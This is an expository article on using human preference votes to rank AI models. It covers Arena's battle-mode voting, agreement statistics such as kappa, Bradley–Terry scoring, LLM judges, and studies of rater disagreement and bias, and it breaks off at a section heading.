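# Human preference labels as uncertain ground truth for evaluating language and vision models

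## From a single vote to a model ranking

Human preference labels record which of two outputs a person preferred. Companies and researchers use them to rank language models, image generators and video generators. The best-known of these rankings come from Arena, a public website where anyone can compare AI models for free. Suppose a visitor asks why the sky is blue and wants an explanation suitable for an eight-year-old. Two answers appear side by side, labeled Model A and Model B. A's answer is four sentences long and compares sunlight to a box of crayons. B's is three times as long, has headings, and explains more accurately how air scatters light, but uses words that few eight-year-olds know. The visitor reads both and votes for A. The site shows the names of the two models only after the vote.

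That click is a preference label, a record that one person preferred A. Other clicks record a preference for B or a tie. The prompt and its two answers make up an item, and the visitor is a rater. Another parent could have clicked the other way on the same item without making a mistake, and a bored one could have clicked at random. Arena turns tens of millions of such clicks into ranked lists of models. Researchers also use preference labels as ground truth, the answers they treat as correct when they score something else, such as a program meant to judge answers as people would. Both uses rely on labels that people dispute, so it matters how the disagreement is handled between the click and the published result.

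### Voting where no answer key exists

SiliconANGLE (2026) describes an ordinary AI benchmark as a set of sample prompts with correct answers, against which developers check a model's output. This works for arithmetic, but nobody can write an answer key for a bedtime explanation, a condolence letter or a video of a dog on a beach, because many different outputs would do and the best one depends partly on what the person asking wanted. Asking raters to compare outputs also avoids a problem with scores out of ten, since two raters who think equally well of an output may give it a seven and a five.

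In Arena's battle mode, the platform picks the two models. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a study of votes from the site's earlier years, lists four buttons: A is better, B is better, tie, and both are bad. Visitors may send follow-up prompts to the same two models before voting. After a vote, the site draws a new pair, even within the same chat, according to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*. Visitors can also compare two named models of their choice or talk to a single model, but only votes cast while the names were hidden count toward the official rankings, according to Arena's *FAQ*. Arena hides the names so that voters cannot reward a company's reputation. Some competitors are unreleased models under codenames. Google's image model Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, for instance, collected votes in 2025 as "Nano-Banana".

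*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critical study of Arena's rankings, traces the site to LMSYS, a collaboration of researchers at UC Berkeley, Stanford and three other universities, which launched it as Chatbot Arena in May 2023. It later took the name LMArena, became a company in 2025, and has been called Arena since January 2026. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the paper that set out the method, drew on about 240,000 votes. The count passed 3 million in April 2025, and by late June 2026 Arena reported more than 82 million votes, 700 million conversations and 10 million monthly users. That is roughly one vote for every eight or nine conversations, partly because the single-model mode has no voting. The rankings therefore reflect only the minority of exchanges in which someone compared two answers and voted.

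They also now support a business. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reports that the company's paid evaluation service has annualized revenue of 100 million dollars and that its customers include the laboratories that appear in the rankings.

Arena keeps separate leaderboards for different kinds of work. Arena's *How It Works* lists text, web development, search and document analysis, along with "vision", which ranks models on understanding images. Other leaderboards cover text-to-image, image editing, text-to-video, image-to-video and video editing. Voting on video works almost the same way, except that visitors must log in and cannot choose the models. Other groups have applied the format to specialist work. *DSArena* (2026) describes Copilot Arena, which shows programmers paired code completions as they work, and SciArena, where people vote on long answers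 to questions about the scientific literature. In DSArena itself, people vote on whole data-science reports.

Visitors to Arena write their own prompts and the site draws a new pair of models each time, so two people rarely vote on the same item. The votes alone therefore cannot show whether a second person would have agreed with the first. Checking this requires new raters to judge a sample of the items. Chiang and colleagues compared crowd votes with expert judgements and reported good agreement.

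The second main setting for preference labels, a fixed dataset with recruited raters, makes repeated judgement easy. Researchers assemble prompts, generate the outputs, and pay crowd workers or experts to label them, often with several people labelling each item. MT-bench is an early example built for chatbots. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, describes it as a set of open-ended questions that test how well a chatbot follows instructions and sustains a conversation over several turns. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) found that MT-bench's rankings hold up better than Arena's when a few votes are removed, probably because it uses expert annotators and carefully constructed prompts. Fixed datasets are smaller, however, and their prompts stay the same while the models improve. Their labels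 also reflect the tastes of the people hired to provide them.

When several raters label the same item, most researchers combine their answers into one pooled label, usually by majority vote. A pooled label of "A" is the same whether the raters split 9 to 0 or 5 to 4. The alternative is a soft label, which preserves the split by recording the share of raters who chose each option.

### Measuring agreement

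The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same label. In an invented example, two people label the same 100 items.

| | Rater 2: A | Rater 2: B | Rater 2: tie | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: A | 30 | 8 | 7 | 45 |
| Rater 1: B | 7 | 24 | 4 | 35 |
| Rater 1: tie | 5 | 6 | 9 | 20 |
| Total | 42 | 38 | 20 | 100 |

The two raters match on the diagonal, 30 + 24 + 9 = 63 items, so raw agreement is 63%. Some of that agreement is due to chance. Rater 1 chose A 45% of the time and rater 2 chose it 42% of the time. If both had chosen randomly and independently at those rates, they would have agreed on A for 0.45 × 0.42 = 18.9% of items. The same calculation gives 0.35 × 0.38 = 13.3% for B and 0.20 × 0.20 = 4.0% for ties, so the total agreement expected by chance is 36.2%.

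Chance-corrected agreement takes this out. The commonest version for two raters is Cohen's kappa, after the psychologist Jacob Cohen. With p_o for the observed agreement and p_e for the agreement that guessing would give,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = (0.630 − 0.362) / (1 − 0.362) = 0.42.

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what guessing gives. These two raters covered 42% of the distance between the two.

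The treatment of ties can change measured agreement considerably. Of the 37 disagreements in the table, only 15 are contradictions, where one person chose A and the other B. The other 22 set a tie against a preference. If we exclude every item that either rater called a tie, 69 items remain, and the raters agree on 54 of them. The same votes then give a raw agreement of 78% and a kappa of 0.56. Readers therefore need to know how a study handled ties before they can interpret its agreement rate.

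Kappa also depends on how evenly raters use the labels. With two options, each chosen half the time, chance agreement is 50% and the formula reduces to κ = 2p_o − 1, so 80% raw agreement gives a kappa of 0.6. If both raters choose A on 90% of items, chance agreement rises to 0.81 + 0.01 = 82%, and the same 80% raw agreement gives a kappa of −0.11, slightly worse than chance. Preference datasets that shuffle which model appears as A tend to have nearly balanced labels.

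Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha measure agreement among more than two raters. Fleiss' kappa requires the same number of labels for every item and computes chance agreement from the overall share of each option. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It can be computed when labels are missing, and an analyst can weight a disagreement between A and B more heavily than one between A and a tie.

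None of these figures shows why raters disagree. Suppose that, for some item, 70% of a pool of raters sincerely prefer A and the other 30% sincerely prefer B. Two raters drawn at random agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, which is not far above a coin toss even though every rater is careful. A pool that unanimously favoured A but contained enough people clicking at random could produce the same 58%. Measured agreement on chatbot answers is well short of complete, and the agreement rate alone is not enough to determine whether the cause is sincere division or carelessness.

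### From votes to scores

A ranking needs one number per model, while each vote concerns only a single pair. Counting wins would not do, because a model that had mostly met weak opponents would come out too high. Arena uses a method that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for experiments with paired comparisons. The Bradley–Terry model gives every competitor i one score, s_i, and lets the difference between two scores fix the odds:

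P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j))).

Two models with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. The odds that i beats j, P/(1 − P), equal exp(s_i − s_j), so adding to the score difference multiplies the odds. If i beats j at odds of 2 to 1 and j beats k at 3 to 1, then i must beat k at 6 to 1, or 86% of the time. The formula requires this even if direct comparisons of i and k show a different rate. The same constraint lets the analyst compare two models that were never paired, using the opponents they share.

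The formula uses only the differences between scores, so a score has no meaning by itself, and adding the same amount to every score changes nothing. The scale therefore needs a chosen reference point. In the version that Huang and colleagues examined, Arena held an older open model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1,114 points.

Arena fits the scores by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the set of scores under which the votes that people actually cast would have been most probable. With two models the calculation fits on a line. Suppose i wins 600 of 1,000 votes and there are no ties. If p is the probability that i wins a vote, the logarithm of the probability of that record is

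600 log p + 400 log(1 − p).

This sum is largest at p = 0.6, where the score difference is the natural logarithm of 0.6/0.4, or 0.405. With hundreds of models, the sum has one term for every vote, and logistic regression fits all the scores together. The fitted scores predict, for each model, as many wins against the opponents it faced as it actually had.

Early on, the site also used Elo, the chess rating system, in a form that adjusts two models' scores after every vote. Its result depends somewhat on the order of the votes. The Bradley–Terry fit uses all the votes at once, so their order makes no difference. Arena also values it because it extends easily to other features of an answer, which the company uses to adjust for style. Outside leaderboards, developers use the Bradley–Terry model to train reward models, which score a language model's outputs during training on human feedback.

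The formula doesn't handle ties, so Arena counts a tie as half a win for each model. Huang and colleagues give a decisive vote weight 2 in the sum, as if the same model had won twice, and count a tie as one win and one loss. Their notation has only three outcomes (win, loss and tie), so "both are good" and "both are bad" are both recorded as ties before the fitting starts.

Chiang and colleagues also suggested discarding ties, which changes the scores. If 100 votes split into 50 for i, 30 for j and 20 ties, i scores 60% when each tie counts as half a win and 62.5% (50 out of 80) when ties are discarded. Counting ties brings the models' scores closer together, which is reasonable if a tie means that a person compared the answers and found them equal, but less so if the person didn't make the effort to choose.

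### What a gap in points means

Arena does not publish the raw scores. Arena multiplies the fitted coefficients by 400 and adds 1,000, to bring them into the range of chess ratings, and calls the change purely cosmetic. On the chess scale a gap of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, so the coefficients have to be in base-10 logarithms before the multiplication. Starting from the natural-logarithm score s in the formula above, the multiplier is 400/ln 10, or about 174. (Multiplying s itself by 400 would turn the 60% win rate into a gap of 162 points, more than twice the correct figure.) In either notation the conversion from a win rate p to a gap is

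gap in points = 400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p)).

For p = 0.52, the odds are 0.52/0.48 = 1.083, whose base-10 logarithm is 0.0348, and the gap is about 14 points. For p = 0.60, the odds are 1.5, the logarithm is 0.176, and the gap is about 70 points.

| Win rate of the stronger model | Odds | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 0 |
| 52% | 1.08 | 14 |
| 55% | 1.22 | 35 |
| 60% | 1.50 | 70 |
| 75% | 3.00 | 191 |
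| 90% | 9.00 | 382 |

Gaps at the top of a leaderboard tend to fall in the upper rows of this table. *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's announcement of the open-source code behind its rankings, includes a worked example using votes the company released in July 2025. Among those models, now long superseded, Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first with 1,124 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked tenth with 1,061. The 63-point gap implies that the first model would beat the tenth in about 59% of votes. The implied win rate for first place over second was 54%.

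Small differences between models take many votes to establish. If two models are compared only with each other, with no ties, and the stronger one wins 52% of the votes, it takes about 2,400 votes for the usual 95% confidence interval to exclude an even match. If it wins 60%, fewer than 100 votes are enough.

Arena publishes such an interval around each score. Since November 2025, it has also published two kinds of rank. The raw rank is the model's place in the order of scores. The rank spread is the range from the best to the worst place the model could hold, given all the models' intervals. Arena defines the best possible rank as 1 plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above this model's interval. The worst is 1 plus the number of other models whose interval has an upper end above the lower end of this model's interval.

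In the July 2025 example, OpenAI's o3 ranked fourth with 1,079 points and an interval from 1,073 to 1,086. Only one model's interval was entirely above o3's, so o3 could have ranked as high as second. Eight of the other nine models had intervals that extended above 1,073, so o3 could have ranked as low as ninth even among these ten. More votes would narrow the interval but would not reduce the disagreement among voters. If people prefer a model 52% of the time, they would still reject it 48% of the time after ten million votes.

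### Automated judges

Human votes are slow and expensive to collect, so many developers use an LLM judge instead, a language model (with or without image input) that replaces the human rater. The developer sends the judge the prompt, both outputs and written instructions for comparing them, then reads "A", "B" or "tie" from its reply. MT-bench popularised this method with OpenAI's GPT-4 as the judge. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* presents the method as a scalable way to approximate human preferences that would otherwise be very costly to obtain. Developers can fit a Bradley–Terry model to the judge's labels, as they would to human votes, to produce a separate ranking.

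Researchers normally validate a judge against people before relying on it. They run it on items that already have human labels and measure how often it gives the same label, with or without a correction for chance. In the agreement table above, the judge takes the place of rater 2. A score of 63% looks poor compared with 100%, but respectable if a second human would also have matched rater 1 on only 63% of the items. Because the human labels are treated as ground truth, a judge loses a point for picking the better answer when a rater carelessly clicked the worse one, and gains points for sharing the raters' biases, such as a preference for long answers.

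### Two assumptions

Validating a judge this way assumes that each item has a right answer and that the human label is a noisy measurement of it. Majority pooling usually relies on the same assumption and counts minority votes as errors. The assumption is doubtful for the explanation of the blue sky, because the two parents who chose differently may both have reported their preferences correctly.

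The Bradley–Terry model does not need a right answer for each item, because it treats each vote as a random outcome whose odds depend on the two models' quality scores. It assumes that each model has a single score that holds for every prompt and every voter. When different groups of voters or kinds of task favour different models, the fitted scores roughly average those preferences, and the resulting ranking may not suit any particular group or task.

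Neither problem is visible from a win rate alone. Suppose that i beats j in 60% of votes, which puts it 70 points ahead on the leaderboard. At least three situations could produce that gap. Raters might agree on every prompt, all preferring i on 60% of prompts and j on the rest. They might instead split 60 to 40 on every prompt, in which case two raters would agree only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. Or i might win 80% of votes on programming and 40% on writing, with half the votes on each, which would make j the better choice for writing.

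## How often raters disagree about text answers, and why

Two raters can disagree about the same pair of answers for at least four reasons, which can't be told apart from the votes alone. One rater may have voted carelessly. In PRISM, a dataset of people's 0-to-100 scores for chatbot replies, one reply merely repeated the user's prompt word for word, and the same person scored it 1 on one occasion and 47 on another. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) take the 47 as a sign that the person had not read the reply properly.

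Raters may also disagree because the request is ambiguous. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is a database program). One answer was a first-person introduction from a robust and scalable server, and the other was a command line ready for a command. Both are sensible readings of the request, but a rater who has one in mind will mark down the other.

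Some disagreements are a matter of taste. Another prompt in the same study asked for a refried-bean recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky", Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem. Both answers were nonsense verse about beans, so raters had little basis for choosing beyond which one they liked.

Finally, one rater may miss an error that another catches. A user asked for an algorithm to find a generator of a group of integers (a number whose powers produce every member of the group), and one answer recommended the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which finds prime numbers. Extra votes would outweigh a careless one, and a mathematician could settle the question about generators, but there is no correct choice between the bean poems, however many people vote.

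### How far raters agree

Zhang and colleagues used two datasets with several labels per item. MultiPref has about 10,000 items, each labeled by four raters, who could call a tie or say that one answer was only slightly better. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 items with three to five raters each. Its raters scored each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5. The researchers inferred a preference from the difference between the two answers' scores, counting one point as slight and two or more as significant. They called an item diverging if raters disagreed about which answer was better and at least one had a significant preference.

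By that definition, raters diverged on 39% of MultiPref items and 24% of HelpSteer2 items. On 11% of MultiPref items and 15% of HelpSteer2 items, raters had significant preferences for opposite answers. Weighted Cohen's kappa, which penalises large differences more than small ones, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. The original HelpSteer2 release excluded the most disputed items, so agreement measured on the public data would have been higher.

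*Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) reports similar agreement on narrower questions than "which is better?". Its dataset, UPHELD, contains conversations by professional writers. Five raters compared a language model's next turn with the writer's own, without knowing which was which. They judged whether the two turns had the same content, whether they had the same style, and whether the model's turn was a reasonable continuation. Across more than 30,000 sets of labels, the mean Cohen's kappa was 0.33, and all five raters agreed on about 25% of the data points.

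These are ratings against a reference, not preference votes, and the raters had detailed written instructions. The reasonableness labels were also overwhelmingly positive, which can lower kappa even when raw agreement is high. In pilot work, the team tried asking which of two turns was more reasonable, but dropped the question because raters struggled to rank one reasonable turn above another consistently. Preference voters have to make much the same judgment when they choose between two good chatbot answers.

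The share of items with full agreement depends heavily on the number of raters. If each rater independently picks the more popular of two options with probability 0.8, two raters agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of items, but five all agree on only 0.8⁵ + 0.2⁵ = 33%. UPHELD's 25% is therefore not as low as it sounds, and the two diverging shares above are not strictly comparable because they come from datasets with different numbers of raters.

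Much of the measured disagreement is about whether two answers are tied. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro (2026) had six people compare 120 pairs of answers that six language models had written to twenty prompts. They dropped one rater who agreed with the others less than the others agreed among themselves, which by construction raises the agreement figure a little. The remaining five had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.47. In 63% of the cases where two of them disagreed, one had called a tie and the other had preferred one answer. When both preferred one answer, they agreed well, with kappas between 0.59 and 0.83 and a mean of 0.68.

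An earlier check in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) shows the same pattern more strongly. Two groups labelled 209 items, giving the same label on 70% of them and opposite preferences on 4.5%. On the other 25.5%, which made up 85% of the disagreements, one group chose "same quality" and the other preferred one of the answers.

Raters who cannot call a tie have to pick an answer even when they are unsure which is better. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 online participants to choose the better of two answers from HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset from Anthropic. Their choices matched the existing labels 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Anthropic's researchers had matched the dataset's raters only 63% of the time.

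Other tasks produce far higher figures. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people scored 300 model responses, and the average correlation between two people's scores was 0.967. The correlation can be that high when responses range from very good to very bad and raters put them in nearly the same order. The same nine people might still disagree about which of two responses of similar quality is better, which is the comparison that matters between leading models.

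### What the disagreements are about

To find out why raters diverged, Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging items from each dataset and sorted the causes into ten categories in four classes. To check consistency, three of them independently labelled 50 more items from each dataset and reached alphas of 0.68 and 0.62. An item can have several causes, so each column of shares adds up to about 160%.

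| Class | Cause | Example of a disputed pair | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified request | Describe a database server, or act as one | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length | Gold or silver necklace as a gift, in 356 words or 53 | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | Two kinds of hot pot, as a numbered list or under headings | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | Two bean recipes in nonsense verse | 14% | 22% |
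| Style | Complexity | Schrödinger's cat at two technical levels | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | Physical discipline for a pet, rejected or explained | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | A garbled sum, declined or attempted | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Comply or refuse | Ideas for a game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Two kinds of refusal | Two ways to reject a loaded question about Latinos | 20% | 0% |
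| Errors | False or broken output | The sieve offered as a way to find generators | 14% | 24% |

Length is the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets, although raters overall tend to favour longer answers. Refusals account for much more of the disagreement in MultiPref, which includes prompts from a dataset about harmful requests. Because the samples are small, any single cause's share could be off by about ten percentage points.

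Zhang and colleagues found that over 75% of disagreements involved factors such as length, complexity or an unclear request, and concluded that most come from individual preferences rather than rater mistakes. The finding is well supported, but the conclusion is weaker because the researchers inferred the causes by reading the answers. Two answers nearly always differ in length or layout, so someone trying to explain a disagreement will usually find a reason. None of the ten categories covers careless votes. The "errors" row counts mistakes in the answers, and a random click on the necklace item would be counted under length.

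*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence that taste plays a part, because it separates what raters notice from how much they care about it. Seven people judged 21 items on which language models had disagreed. Two raters chose the same overall winner 57.6% of the time, but agreed 92.8% of the time when asked about a single attribute, such as which answer was more specific. So most of them saw the same differences but weighed them differently. One item about home workouts shows how this can happen, though the judges were LLMs, not people. All 19 judges found one answer more specific, and the 18 with a stable opinion found the other more insightful, yet the 19 split 8 to 11 on which was better.

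The human part of that study is small and the researchers picked the cases, so 92.8% is not an estimate for preference data in general. Agreement also varied by attribute. When two LLM judges chose different winners, they agreed on which answer was less harmful 91.5% of the time but agreed on factual accuracy only 64.2% of the time. Cao and colleagues warn that disagreement alone does not make a question subjective, since outside evidence can settle a factual claim.

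Zhang and colleagues also tested whether reward models' scores reflect divided opinion. They trained some models on majority or average labels and others on every individual label. One model, trained on pooled HelpSteer2 labels, predicts a helpfulness score for each answer. Its scores for the two answers being compared differed by 1.57 points on average where raters agreed on a winner, and by 0.86 where most called a tie. Where raters had significant preferences in opposite directions, the gap was 1.34, closer to the gap for a clear win than for a tie.

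A small gap between two answers' predicted scores was also useless for identifying items that divided raters. The test measured how often a model ranked an item with sharply diverging labels as more divided than another item, which guessing would get right half the time. Conventional reward models trained for the study were right 44% to 49% of the time. Models that predicted a spread of scores for each answer were right 58% to 65% of the time, and were about as accurate at picking the preferred answer. Raters' individual labels therefore contained a usable signal that the standard method had ignored.

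An LLM judge named a winner about as often when MultiPref's raters diverged (74% of items) as when they agreed (73%). Choosing a winner when raters disagree can penalise a model for reasonable behaviour. In another benchmark, WildBench, one model responded to six unclear prompts by asking what the user meant, and it lost on five of them.

### The same rater, asked twice

Careless votes cannot be identified from the answers themselves, so the only direct test is to have the same person judge the same item again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of chatbot answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Only one answer in each pair drew on stored personal information. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the same pairs again, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same answer both times for 51 pairs (68.0%).

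People kept their original preference in 73.9% of the pairs where they had first called one answer much better, and in 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. The researchers thought the weak preferences too unstable to test models on and kept only the strong ones. But the groups had only 46 and 29 pairs, so the difference could be due to chance, and the 95% interval around the overall rate runs from roughly 57% to 79%. Some of the 24 changes may have been moves to "about the same" rather than reversals. Even so, these people were judging replies to their own questions, where preferences should be about as stable as in any setting.

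A repeat rate of 68% limits how often different raters can agree. Ignoring ties, a rater who has a favourite on every item but votes for it only 80% of the time will repeat a vote with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Two such raters with the same favourite also agree 68% of the time, and two with opposite favourites agree 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time. An observed agreement of 60% between raters would then mean that they shared a favourite on about 78% of items, since 0.78 × 0.68 + 0.22 × 0.32 ≈ 0.60. Most of their disagreement would therefore come from inconsistent voting rather than different preferences.

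*How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) measures both how well annotators agree with themselves and how well they agree with one another on a single task, though not a preference task. They identified techniques of social influence, and labelled some material both before and after a long stretch of this work. Their average alpha was 0.442 with their own earlier labels and about 0.32 with one another. This means they disagreed with themselves 0.56 times as much as expected by chance, and with one another 0.68 times as much, so their self-disagreement was about four-fifths of their disagreement with others. Some of the self-disagreement may be due to learning, because they had gained experience in between.

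There is little evidence on longer gaps. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) asked experts to re-score business proposals after about three months. Only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, while 37.5% rose and 25% fell by one point. All three figures are multiples of one eighth, so the number of cases may have been very small. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), one person re-rated generated images after six months, and the weighted kappa between the new and earlier ratings was 0.54.

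In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters judged how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. When they later rated some of the pairs again in reverse order, every new rating fell within one point of the old one. The experts who re-scored business proposals also stayed within one point, so this result doesn't show that the similarity ratings were steadier.

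Ghafouri and colleagues found accidental repeats in PRISM, where the same person had scored near-identical exchanges. In 136 of 683 such pairs (20%), the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. In 44 of those 136 pairs, the prompt, the reply and the model were exactly the same. One person who wrote "Hello" gave the same greeting in reply scores of 10, 50 and 100.

The researchers sorted the 44 cases by what seemed to have gone wrong. They classed 25 as "non-attitudes", a term from survey research for answers that people give without having an opinion. For example, raters had to give a number even for a routine greeting, which few people have much of a view on. Another 14 seemed to be preferences that people formed on the spot from whatever they noticed at the time. One person gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, and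 may have found it balanced when giving the higher score and evasive when giving the lower. Four cases looked like misreadings, and one looked like a real but unsettled opinion. Because the researchers started from inconsistent scores, these counts do not show how common each type is among labels in general.

Asking raters to explain their votes would probably not expose the problem. In Wu's experiment, participants were asked to justify their choices, but were sometimes shown the answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it. They missed 91% of 200 such swaps. One participant rejected an answer that called Lucifer a planet, then praised it as "specific and accurate". Participants saw only one answer when justifying their choice, so poor memory for unfamiliar text could explain much of this, and the original votes may not have been arbitrary. Still, a fluent justification is weak evidence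 that a label records a considered preference.

### What one vote per item hides

Arena's votes seldom include a second opinion on the same item. For estimating an average, that is the efficient way to collect votes.

Let p_i be the probability that a rater drawn at random from the pool prefers model A's answer on item i, leaving ties aside. A study draws n items at random and collects K independent votes on each, making B = nK votes in all. Its estimate of A's win rate is the share of those votes that went to A. The estimate varies for two reasons. A different draw of items might suit A better or worse, and different raters might vote differently on the same items. For a single item, the average of its K votes has variance

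Var(p_i) + E(p_i(1 − p_i)) / K.

The first term is the spread of p_i from item to item. The second starts from p_i(1 − p_i), the variance of a single yes-or-no vote, averages it over items and divides it by K because the votes on an item partly cancel. Averaging over n independent items divides everything by n, which equals B/K, so

Var(win rate) = [K·Var(p_i) + E(p_i(1 − p_i))] / B.

K multiplies only the first term. When the total number of votes is fixed, each extra vote on an old item means one fewer vote for a new item, so one vote per item (K = 1) gives the smallest variance whenever items differ at all.

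The same choice hides the pattern of agreement. If w is the average of p_i, then Var(p_i) = E(p_i²) − w² and E(p_i(1 − p_i)) = w − E(p_i²). At K = 1 the two terms add, E(p_i²) cancels, and the variance is w(1 − w)/B however the raters are divided, the same as for B tosses of one coin that lands on A with probability w.

The table compares three ways to reach a 60% win rate with 1,000 votes. The standard error is the square root of the variance, in percentage points.

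| Pattern | Two raters agree | Standard error, 1,000 items with 1 vote | Standard error, 200 items with 5 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every prompt splits raters 60/40 | 52% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Half the prompts split 80/20 and half 40/60 | 60% | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 60% of prompts unanimous for A, 40% for B | 100% | 1.5 | 3.5 |

In the top row, the choice of prompts makes no difference, so collecting five votes per item does not reduce precision. A developer who has only one vote per item, even for millions of items, cannot tell which row applies without other information, such as the type of prompt.

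Giving some items a second vote would reveal the pattern without adding to the total, since 1,000 votes could cover 800 items once and 100 items twice. In the bottom row, this raises the standard error from 1.5 to 1.7 points, and the 100 repeated items are enough to show whether two raters agree about half the time or always.

The case for one vote per item also depends on new items costing nothing. If an item costs c to produce and a vote costs v, the number of votes per item that gives the most precise estimate for a given budget is K = √(c·E(p_i(1 − p_i)) / (v·Var(p_i))). With the middle pattern, and items four times as expensive as votes, K is √(4 × 0.20 / 0.04), or between four and five. On Arena, visitors supply the prompts, which lowers c and brings the best K closer to one.

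Comparing labels from different raters cannot show whether they disagree because their tastes differ or because each rater is inconsistent. Suppose votes on an item split 60/40 between answers A and B. Two raters will agree 52% of the time if 60% of raters always choose A and the rest always choose B, but also if every rater chooses at random with a 60% chance of picking A. If the same rater labels the item twice, the two votes will always match in the first case and will match only 52% of the time in the second. Only studies that collect repeat labels from the same rater can distinguish these cases, and those studies are small and scattered.

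### Error to average away, or information about people

Taking the majority label reduces error when raters' mistakes are independent and in the minority. If five raters each independently pick the correct answer 80% of the time, their majority is correct 94% of the time. But when most raters share a mistake, a larger panel makes the wrong label more certain. This would happen if an answer wrongly claimed that the sieve finds generators, and only 40% of raters noticed the error while the rest preferred that answer.

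Pooling votes works even less well for differences in taste. If 60% of the rater pool prefers answer A and 40% prefers B, a majority of five randomly chosen raters will favor A about 68% of the time and B about 32%, so the label depends partly on who is chosen. With 101 raters, the majority would favor A about 98% of the time, and the label would look secure even though two in five people still preferred B.

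Averaging can also fail because inconsistent raters lean in one direction. Ghafouri and colleagues examined PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. On a 100-point scale, the more consistent half gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than the less consistent half. Removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Some of the gap may arise because a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. If any of it reflects a real difference in how the two groups judge harm, adding more raters of the same kind will not remove the bias.

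The opposite view is that disagreement is useful information about people. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) proposes the term "human label variation" for cases where the question is subjective or several answers are plausible, and argues that researchers should keep this variation. Lin and colleagues extend the argument to experts, who may apply different but reasonable standards to the same business proposal. On this view, if raters split 60/40 in favor of answer A, the correct result is a soft label that records the split, because a pooled label of "A" discards information about the raters.

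Ghafouri and colleagues object to both positions because both assume that every label records a preference. A 60/40 split over two greetings may not reflect anyone's values. They accept that someone who picks A in three contexts out of four has a weak preference worth learning from, but they would exclude or downweight labels where there was probably no preference. A simpler explanation is that raters were not paying attention. The researchers reply that people who passed attention checks were still inconsistent, which rules out severe carelessness but not occasional lapses in attention.

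The evidence favours treating disagreement as information when the request is unclear or the answers differ in style, and as error when a fact is at stake or a rater chooses differently when asked again. Few datasets let researchers make that choice for each item. Even Zhang and colleagues, who argue against treating dissent as noise, recommend removing divisive prompts from general benchmarks. This makes the comparison fairer to a model that asks for clarification, but the benchmark then omits the prompts on which users differ most. Zhang and colleagues could study these disagreements only because the teams behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2 still had each rater's label, though both datasets were first released with only pooled labels.

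## Length, formatting and confident tone

Adding raters does not correct for a mistake or preference that most of them share, such as a liking for long answers. Suppose models A and B give equally good answers, but B's are longer, and the length alone raises B's share of the votes from 50% to 55%. B then sits 35 points higher on the leaderboard. The 95% interval for B's win rate runs from about 52% to 58% after 1,000 votes, and from 54.7% to 55.3% after 100,000. Someone using either result to judge content would wrongly conclude that B is better, and the larger sample would make that conclusion look more certain.

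If a shared taste shifts the win rate by b, the expected squared error of an estimate from n votes is

b² + w(1 − w)/n,

where w is the win rate that the votes converge on. With b = 0.05 and w = 0.55, the two terms are equal at about 100 votes. Beyond that, most of the error is bias, which further votes can't reduce.

Random clicks spread evenly over the models narrow every rating gap, but they don't put the wrong model ahead, as a shared taste, such as one for longer answers, can. If a fifth of voters toss a coin and the rest prefer model i 60% of the time, i wins 58% of the votes and its rating lead shrinks from 70 points to 56. A shared taste can also raise agreement. If every rater picks the longer answer 90% of the time, regardless of content, two raters agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of items, which is more than people usually do on chatbot answers.

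If a ranking is meant to show which responses people like, it should reflect their preference for longer ones. But that preference distorts a ranking that buyers read as a measure of accuracy.

### How often the longer answer wins

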